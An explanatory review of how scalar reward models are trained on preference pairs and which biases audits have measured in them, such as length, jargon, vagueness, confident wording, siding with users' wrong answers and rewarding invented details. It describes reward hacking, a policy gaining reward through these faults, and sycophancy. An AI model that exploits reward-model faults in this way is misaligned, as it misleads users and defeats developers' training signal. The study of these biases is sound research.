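# Biases of scalar reward models trained on preference data, and whether written rationales reduce them

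## What is a scalar reward model, and how is it trained?

A scalar reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers build such models because most requests to a chatbot, unlike arithmetic problems, have no answer that a program can easily check. For stories, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists creativity, pace and plot as qualities that people judge and software does not verify. Developers collect comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train a second language model, the *policy*, or to filter the policy's responses.

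The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to preference data, then optimise the policy against the reward model's scores. Lambert credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's early success but warns that its reward signal is "at best a proxy objective". Where the scores differ from what people value, optimisation moves the policy toward the scores.

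### Preference data

A scalar reward model is trained on *preference pairs*. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and a labeller has marked one response as better (*chosen*) and the other as worse (*rejected*). The labeller may be a person or a language model given careful instructions, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists both as usual practice.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and saw two possible replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on a separate task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful"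 meant. Reward models trained mainly on data from one task did much worse than chance on data from the other.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the labeller. They took 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for the scores. This produced 340,025 pairs, compared with the 118,263 they count in the helpfulness part of HH. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes a simplified version that people often use for training, in which the response with the highest overall score is the chosen one and a random pick from the other three is the rejected one.

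Cui and colleagues already worried about accidental patterns, so they put weak and strong models from the same family into the pool to keep any single writing style from always accompanying the better answer. Wang and colleagues object to the labeller, GPT-4. They put its accuracy as a judge at 86.0% on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and note that it is known to prefer its own responses and those of models that write like it.

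More than 6,400 human annotators in 77 countries and regions labelled the 40,476 samples in HelpSteer3-Preference. Three to five annotators rated each sample on a scale from -3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justified their rating in a sentence or two. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded samples where even those three differed widely, and averaged the three ratings for each remaining sample. Agreement between annotators was very high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), though the filtering must have produced some of that, as the team acknowledges.

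Most of this detail is discarded before training. HelpSteer3's scale records how strongly people preferred a response, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of preference in training, but the Llama 3 team stopped doing so after seeing diminishing returns. Standard training also leaves out the written justifications, because its objective has no term for them.

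### The reward head

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a *hidden state*, a list of some thousands of numbers that encodes the text so far, and its last layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, engineers remove that last layer and attach a *reward head*, which turns the hidden state into a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. *CRISP* (2026), which built two such models on small versions of the open model Qwen3, gives the usual formula:

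$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ the hidden state at the final token of the response. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight in $\mathbf{w}$, adds up the products and adds the constant $b$. The model outputs only the resulting score, with no explanation of why the response received it.

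The weights in the head start out random, while the rest of the network starts with the weights it learned from predicting text. The preference pairs alone determine which direction in the hidden state corresponds to a higher reward.

Recipes differ in how much of the network they train. *CRISP* trained all of it. *OR Else* (2026) froze a one-billion-parameter Llama model and trained only a slightly deeper head, with about a million parameters, on 8,000 pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and got its best results from a single pass through the data. Lambert reports that a single pass is the norm, because longer training tends to overfit.

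### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one label. Most scalar reward models take theirs from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In their model every item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. If each strength is the exponential of a score, the probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ becomes

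$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts the network to make the average loss over the dataset as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one scores 0.2, the difference is 1. The predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is then $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If both responses score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

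Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a strength proportional to $1 - P$. In the example, the push is 0.27. Once the chosen response leads by 4 points, it is under 0.02, and the pair has almost no further effect on training. The push is 0.5 when the scores are tied and grows toward 1 as the model scores the rejected response further above the chosen one. A mislabeled pair therefore has more influence the more confidently the model had ranked it correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this weighting as an implicit focus on hard examples, but is slightly off in saying that the push is largest for pairs with similar scores.

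### What the labels leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the probability at 0.73. The added constant can also differ between prompts without changing the loss, so scores of 3 for a poem and 1 for tax advice do not show that the poem is the better response. More data would not remove this ambiguity. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that, under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine the true reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

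This gap does little harm, because the score is mainly used to compare responses to the same prompt. A more serious gap is that the label doesn't record why the labeller preferred a response. If the preferred response is more accurate, longer and more polite than its rival, the label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this causal ambiguity and argues that a scalar model can compensate only by pooling many pairs. If a large share of the chosen responses are detailed or polite, the model may then learn to reward detail and politeness on all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant.

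Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 60% of pairs, and a reward model can detect only which response is longer. It minimizes its average loss by adding a fixed bonus of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, to the longer response's reward, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.673. If the share were 80%, the best bonus would be 1.39 and the loss would fall to 0.50. Real reward models detect far more than length, and they may give little weight to a feature when another predicts the label better. But a model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses in a way its other features don't already account for.

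The training loss is the same whether people value length or the dataset's makers produced the pattern by accident. An accidental pattern of this kind is called a *dataset artefact*. Wang and colleagues cite a clear example that earlier work had reported in RewardBench, where the chosen responses to mathematics prompts put the final answer in a typeset box and the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer". A model could rank those pairs without following the mathematics. RewardBench is a test set, but learning a similar artefact in training data would lower the loss just as well. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues write that the data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from one that matters.

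### How the score steers another model

The simplest use is *best-of-N*. The policy writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

*RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that best-of-N leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Developers also use the same kind of ranking to pick good responses for a new training set. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for it. If the ranking is faulty, a larger $N$ still makes the batch more likely to contain a strong response. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, warns that a larger $N$ may also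 make it easier to find a response that scores well because of the reward model's errors.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without some restraint the policy could drift a long way from ordinary text in pursuit of a higher number, so developers charge it for the distance it moves from its starting point:

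$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each response than the starting model did. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

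$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lambert derives this by dividing the objective by $-\beta$, which turns it into something to minimise, and moving the reward inside the logarithm. This leaves a divergence between $\pi$ and the right-hand side above, plus a term that does not involve $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is where $\pi$ equals that right-hand side.

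If the starting model gives equal probability to the earlier responses with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the optimal policy produces the first about 7 times as often as the second when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. The unknown constant for each prompt doesn't affect the policy, because it multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels. The size of the gaps between scores does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. As Lamparth and colleagues stress, two reward models can therefore agree on the order of every pair of responses and still lead to different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate ranking can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

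The same formula gives the effect of a fault in the reward model on the optimal policy. If a feature adds 0.2 to a response's score without improving its quality, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response with that feature by about 7, relative to an equally good response without it. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, but it pushes the policy in this direction. Gaining reward through such faults instead of through better responses is called *reward hacking*.

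### Bias and plain error

A reward model can misjudge a response without being biased. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from error. A judgement should depend only on $Q$, the qualities of the responses that bear on the task, but it may also depend on $Z$, attributes such as tone, length or formatting, and on $C$, the context around the responses. A judge makes an error when it gets $Q$ itself wrong, and it is biased when changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically shift its verdicts while $Q$ stays fixed.

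Zhou and colleagues distinguish a judge's errors from its biases. In one of their examples, the judge compares two answers to a question about the square root of 36. The first answer is 6. The second is 7, with the explanation that 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36. A judge that prefers the second answer has made an error, because it missed the incorrect multiplication. An example of bias is regularly preferring the longer of two correct and equally good explanations. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for mixing the two, for instance by listing a failure to notice fallacies as a kind of bias. Their own measure therefore starts from cases that the judge originally got right. The distinction matters in practice because a more capable model might notice the incorrect multiplication but still favour longer answers.

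Bias is harder to identify for some features than for others. An answer may be longer because it contains a step that the reader needs. Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as spurious only if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed, and they acknowledge that length may not meet this definition where it correlates with real quality. Error can also lead to bias. A scalar model that cannot follow an argument still lowers its training loss by relying on whatever surface features correlate with the label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes this tendency to the scalar model's lack of reasoning. The cleanest test of bias is therefore a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature under test.

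A *generative reward model* is a language model trained to judge by writing text, usually a *rationale* (its reasons, in ordinary language) followed by a verdict or a score. It has no reward head. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) hope that this design will let people read and check the reasons, and that a model trained to produce reasons as well as verdicts will pick up less of the bias in the labels.

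## Which biases have been found in scalar reward models, and how large are they?

Many features that have little to do with quality affect the scores of scalar reward models. Researchers have measured effects for length, lists, technical vocabulary, vagueness, agreement with the user, confident wording, the order of the options in a question and the number of spaces between words. The effects vary greatly in size between models, and the effect of length also varies in direction. All the scalar models in these studies are openly available and have at most 27 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the private reward models of large AI companies.

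### How researchers measure a bias

The easiest method is correlation. To test for a length bias, a researcher scores many responses with the reward model and checks whether the scores rise with word count. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length, found that response length correlated with the labels in preference datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) builds on that result.

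A correlation between length and score does not show that a reward model is biased, because longer answers are sometimes better. The correlation can also come from differences between prompts. If a model gives higher scores on prompts that call for essays, its scores will correlate with length even if length never affects which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

The correlation between response length and reward can be much larger when responses to different prompts are pooled than when it is computed within each prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score the responses in RewardBench 2, a widely used test set for reward models. All five tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. The paper also sampled 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts and computed the correlation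 within each prompt. The average size of these correlations was only 0.10. The prompts differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the pooled correlation has little to do with choosing between answers to the same prompt.

The test set itself may add to the correlation between scores and length. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for shortcuts in labelled text and applies it to RewardBench 2 without using a reward model. Length and formatting helped to predict the labels. In a subset whose design should have kept the labels neutral, length still changed the odds of a label by a factor of 2.0. A reward model that ranks such data correctly will produce scores that correlate with length whether or not it relies on length.

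Counterfactual pairs come closer to a cause. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a bias toward a feature $A$ as the average gap in score between the two versions of a response:

$$\text{strength}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[r(x, y_i^{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_i^{\text{without }A})\big]$$

The average runs over prompts $x$ and pairs $i$.

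Pairs of responses that differ in only one feature are hard to make. Researchers usually ask another language model to rewrite a response, and the rewriter may also improve the prose or change a fact. Bharadwaj and colleagues address this with an existing method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). A language model rewrites the response to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites, so both versions contain the changes the rewriter tends to make. Wang and colleagues instead use rewriters from three companies and check that the effect appears with each.

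When two responses differ in only one feature, a difference in their scores shows that the feature affects the score, but not that the reward model is biased. People may like the feature too, in which case the model has learned their preference correctly. To call the effect a bias, researchers need to know which of the two versions people choose.

### Style features compared with human votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran that comparison for five features common in text from language models: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For length, structure and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical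 techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language technology. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the responses and the rewrites.

Four of the seven models in the study were scalar reward models, with 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters. All four had trained on the same collection of about 80,000 preference pairs from the AI developer Skywork. The other three were prompted judges: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A majority vote among three people decided each pair. The team hired annotators for four of the features, but three authors voted on vagueness because those questions needed expertise.

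The study reports two numbers for each feature. The *skew* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The *miscalibration* is the share in which the model and the human majority choose differently. If $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, and $h_i$ is 1 when most people prefer the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, then

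$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

The study's headline results are a skew of more than 60% and a miscalibration of 39.4%, but the results differ widely between features. Structure had by far the highest skew, with the scalar models picking the more structured version 89.5% of the time. This isn't evidence of bias, because people picked that version about as often as the models did, and the models disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of those pairs.

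Scalar models picked longer, vaguer and more jargon-heavy versions far more often than people did. They picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so a test that treated 50% as neutral would have missed the bias toward jargon. For vagueness, the models picked the vaguer version about 61% of the time. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness.

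On sycophancy, the scalar models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, but they disagreed with the majority of the three human voters on 40.6% of the pairs. Noise in the votes could account for much of that disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how far the voters agreed with each other, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Random voting would average 75% on this scale. The voters scored 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length, compared with 77.3% on jargon, 80.7% on structure and 85.7% on vagueness.

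For sycophancy and length, the majority vote on any one pair is therefore a poor guide to what people in general would prefer, and an unbiased model would disagree with many of those votes. The overall rates are more reliable. People preferred the longer answer 33.7% of the time, whereas random voting would have pulled that rate toward 50%.

Some of the pairs differ in more than the intended feature. In the published example for length, the short answer credits exercise with better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long one also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so it has more information as well as more words. In the published example for vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is prose. The same models nearly always favoured structure, so part of the vagueness effect may be due to structure.

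The study also measured how the difference in each feature correlated with the choice of the better response in the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was -0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for the choices of a strong reward model, so people slightly disfavored these features while the reward model favored them.

The prompted judges chose the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, far more often than people or the scalar models did, and they differed most from people on length and vagueness. They were told to give the verdict first and a short justification afterwards, so the result does not show whether reasoning before the verdict would have helped.

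### Five reward models on questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues avoid the problem of noisy votes by testing mostly on questions with a correct answer. They use school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems, where a reward model should score a correct answer above an incorrect one whatever the wording. Three of their five models come from Skywork's V2 series, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. One comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the oldest is a 2023 model from the OpenAssistant project, built on a small language model called DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues call all five high-quality, though the DeBERTa model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 is only 26.4%.

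The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and its results on three of the bias tests. The hedging column is in percentage points, and all other results are in per cent.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Ranks a short correct answer above a wrong one | Ranks a long correct answer above a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
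|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 26.4 | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

Models that score high on RewardBench 2 can still have large biases. The top-ranked Skywork-V2-Llama-8B loses more accuracy to hedging than three of the other models. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores nearly 80% on the benchmark but favors the user's wrong answer in more than half the cases.

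**Length.** For each mathematics problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184 words, then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. The DeBERTa model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions at similar lengths, but it picked the padded correct solution 83.7% of the time, which shows the classic bias toward longer answers. The four newer models showed the opposite bias. Padding the correct solution lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points, so they often gave a higher score to the shorter, incorrect one.

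Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Part of the effect could have a less worrying explanation, because padding makes a solution worse to read and a small model that triples the length of a derivation may introduce mistakes. But neither reason justifies ranking a wrong answer above a padded one that is still correct.

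On RewardBench 2, these four models tended to give higher scores to longer responses, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, which is the opposite of what the controlled test found. The two audits also differ on length, because the scalar models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured longer answers. Those models had trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, the questions were open-ended, and the longer versions could contain extra information. Any of these could explain the difference.

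**Confident wording.** The study compared plain answers ("The answer is...") with the same answers after an opening that expressed doubt. A capable reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models penalised hedging too heavily. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.

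The models also scored confident wording higher when both answers were wrong. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain one in 0.7% of cases on multiple-choice mathematics and in 2.4 to 10% of cases on the other three datasets. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one dataset of factual questions, where it scored the hedged version higher in 62.6% of cases.

In the mathematics results, the four newer models favoured the plain version of the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time when they had ranked the answers correctly, and at least 99.4% of the time when they had ranked them incorrectly. A reward model might reasonably favour directness when it can tell that the answer is correct, but that doesn't explain the second figure. In a related test, the team attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the label with the highest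 score matched the model's accuracy. The best rank correlation was 0.35, and for the DeBERTa model it was close to zero.

**Agreement with the user.** In the sycophancy test, each question included an added sentence in which the user proposed an answer. The test used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so siding with a wrong suggestion could not count as sensible deference. The models gave the highest score to the user's wrong answer in 23.7 to 63.3% of cases. Most did worst in mathematics, where AllenAI-Llama-8B did so in 75.6% of cases.

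Some of this may be instability rather than agreement with the user. When the same test uses correct suggestions, a model that already had the right answer should always keep it, because the user is confirming it. Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B kept it in 95.9% of cases and AllenAI-Llama-8B in 99.6%, but Skywork-V2-Llama-8B did so in only 89.3% and the DeBERTa model in 60.2%. Almost any change to the question seems to upset the DeBERTa model's ranking, while AllenAI-Llama-8B does follow the user.

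This is a narrower kind of sycophancy than the one Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Their flattering responses validated the user's opinion in tone, often on matters of taste, and the scalar models preferred them no more than people did. A reward model that passes that test can still favor a response that gives up a correct sum for a different one the user proposed.

**Order of options.** When a question lists possible answers, the position of the correct one can affect a scalar model's accuracy. This differs from the order bias of judges that read two responses together, which a scalar model cannot have because it reads one response at a time. When the list appeared as ordinary text, moving the correct answer between the first and last place changed the DeBERTa model's accuracy by 12.8 to 37.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For the newer models, the gap ranged from zero to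 24.3 points and was largest for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B on mathematics. The DeBERTa model favoured the last place, while the newer ones generally favoured the first.

**Model-specific style.** Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. They measured how probable a response $y$ is under a language model $m$, per byte of text, and subtracted the median of the same measure over a panel of other models:

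$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m} \frac{\log P_p(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

A high value means that the text is more typical of $m$ than of the others. Across ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and 4,800 responses, the average size of the correlation between this value and the reward was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model, and it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Squaring these correlations suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward rank on average, and up to 16% in single cases.

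The team concludes that model-specific style biases the rewards. Their evidence for this is the weakest they present, because it is a correlation that does not control for answer quality. If one language model writes better answers than the rest of the panel, even an unbiased reward model will give higher rewards to text typical of that model.

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar et al., 2025) partly addresses how reward models treat different groups of people, which neither audit tests. Prefix bias is a shift in preference caused by a small change to the opening of a prompt, such as a statement of the user's race or gender.

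### Searching for biases without a list

Both audits began with a list of suspected biases. Wang and colleagues built a search that starts without one and ran it on Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. They came up with 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, and had language models generate prompts on each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read the answers and their scores and proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring answers.

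The search tests each proposed feature on counterfactual pairs, which are versions of a response with and without the feature. It keeps the features that raise the reward model's score most while making the response worse according to a judge, here Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model then writes variations on those features, and the search repeats. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average and the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. Using a judge instead of human voters saves money, but the search will miss any preference that the judge and the reward model share.

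As a check, the team first measured seven known formatting features. On a broad mix of prompts, bold text raised the score by 0.39, emojis lowered it by 2.20, exclamations lowered it by 1.02, and lists had almost no effect (0.02). On requests for how-to guides, however, lists raised the score by 2.30, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a predicted preference of about 91% for the response with lists. An average over all prompts would have hidden this effect.

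The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them replicated on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was three spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found by accident. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature, which lowered the reward model's score. A variation, extra spaces, raised the score by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The effect appeared on most, but not all, topics that call for conversational text.

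A more serious candidate bias appeared on questions about events that never happened, where the reward model favoured answers that quoted a named official without giving a source. In a follow-up test, the rewriters added specific false details to the answers. This raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with false details only 15.6% of the time. The same Skywork model nearly always scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones in the tests by Fein and colleagues. A policy could exploit both faults by inventing details and stating them firmly.

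Not all of the 10 biases are plainly faults. One is towards suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, and another is towards including a short checklist for reporting misconduct to a platform or the police. The judge marked both down, but some people would welcome them. A third bias is much harder to defend. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught.

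The search could also miss biases, because it can start only from features that appear in some of the sampled answers, and the team ran it on a single family of reward models. They add that a policy may never learn some of these habits, such as writing triple spaces, because they are so far from what a language model normally writes.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for unknown biases in a different reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, by generating explanations for the model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and filtering those explanations with counterfactual tests. Six candidate biases remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Because the sample was so small, these are better treated as biases to investigate than as measured effects. *BiasScope* (2026) searches automatically for biases in prompted judges rather than scalar reward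 models.

The table below lists the main effects. Unless an entry gives another measure, rates are the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the version with the feature.

| Bias | Test | Size of effect | Scalar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, open questions | Rewritten pairs and human votes | 60.1%, against 33.7% for people | Four trained on Skywork data (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
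| Length, mathematics | Padded correct answer against a wrong one | Accuracy up 34.2 points for DeBERTa, down 7.5 to 25 points for the others | DeBERTa and four newer models (Fein and colleagues) |
| Structure | Rewritten pairs and human votes | 89.5%, about the same as people | Four trained on Skywork data (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Lists | Rewritten pairs | Score up 2.30 on how-to requests, 0.02 on mixed prompts | Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (Wang and colleagues) |
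| Jargon | Rewritten pairs and human votes | 47.5%, against 20.9% for people | Four trained on Skywork data (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Vagueness | Rewritten pairs and expert votes | About 61%, far above people | Four trained on Skywork data (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
| Flattering tone | Rewritten pairs and human votes | Slightly below people, who chose it about half the time | Four trained on Skywork data (Bharadwaj and colleagues) |
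| Siding with a user's wrong answer | User's suggestion added to the question | 23.7 to 63.3% of questions first answered correctly | DeBERTa and four newer models (Fein and colleagues) |
| Confident wording | Hedged correct answer against a plain wrong one | Accuracy down 9.4 to 30.6 points | DeBERTa and four newer models (Fein and colleagues) |
| Order of options | Correct option listed first or last | Accuracy gap up to 37.2 points for DeBERTa, up to 24.3 for the others | DeBERTa and four newer models (Fein and colleagues) |
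| Model-specific style | Correlation with relative likelihood | 0.08 to 0.12 on average | DeBERTa and four newer models (Fein and colleagues) |
| Invented details | Rewritten pairs and a model judge | Score up 2.52; judge preferred them 15.6% of the time | Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (Wang and colleagues) |
| Triple spaces | Rewritten pairs and a model judge | Score up 0.41 on political questions; judge preferred them 3% of the time | Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (Wang and colleagues) |

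## How does a skew in the data become a bias in the reward model and then in the trained model?

The chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than the rejected ones. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that chosen responses had 13 to 36% more words on average in four large datasets.

| Collection | Labeller | Pairs | Average words, chosen | Average words, rejected | Gap |
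|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow (a mixture of open datasets) | Mixed | 700,000 | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 49,865 | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback, simplified version | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 198 | 175 | 13% |

A gap between the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses does not show how often the longer response wins, because a few very long winners could produce the gap even if the longer response won only half the time.

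Winning answers on Chatbot Arena are 20% longer than losing ones, but this doesn't show that labellers like length. In the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, which also used Arena questions, people picked the longer version only about a third of the time. Both results can hold if stronger chatbots also write longer answers, because voters who choose the better answer would then tend to choose the longer one too.

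When GPT-4 labels the data, the labels reflect its own preferences. Zhang and colleagues removed a formatting feature from responses and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the versions with and without it, using 200 pairs per feature. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.3% and the one with emojis 86.8%. In the datasets, both people and GPT-4 tended to choose responses with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The paper also gives two examples in which GPT-4 reversed its ranking of two answers once the lower-ranked one had better formatting.

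UltraFeedback has the smallest gap in length, although GPT-4 labelled it too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because GPT-4 had to score four specific qualities, such as truthfulness, and those scores decided the winner. They did not test this explanation, and UltraFeedback also differs from AlpacaEval in its prompts and in the models that wrote the responses.

These averages only loosely predict a finished model's biases. FsfairX, a scalar reward model trained on the RLHFlow mixture, favours links and disfavours exclamation marks, which matches the small differences in its training data. Zhang and colleagues used the probabilities of Zephyr, a chatbot trained on the simplified UltraFeedback pairs, as reward scores. Zephyr favoured exclamation marks in 72% of comparisons, although the rejected responses in its training data contain them slightly more often than the chosen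 ones (24.0% against 22.5%).

### When a skew becomes a weight

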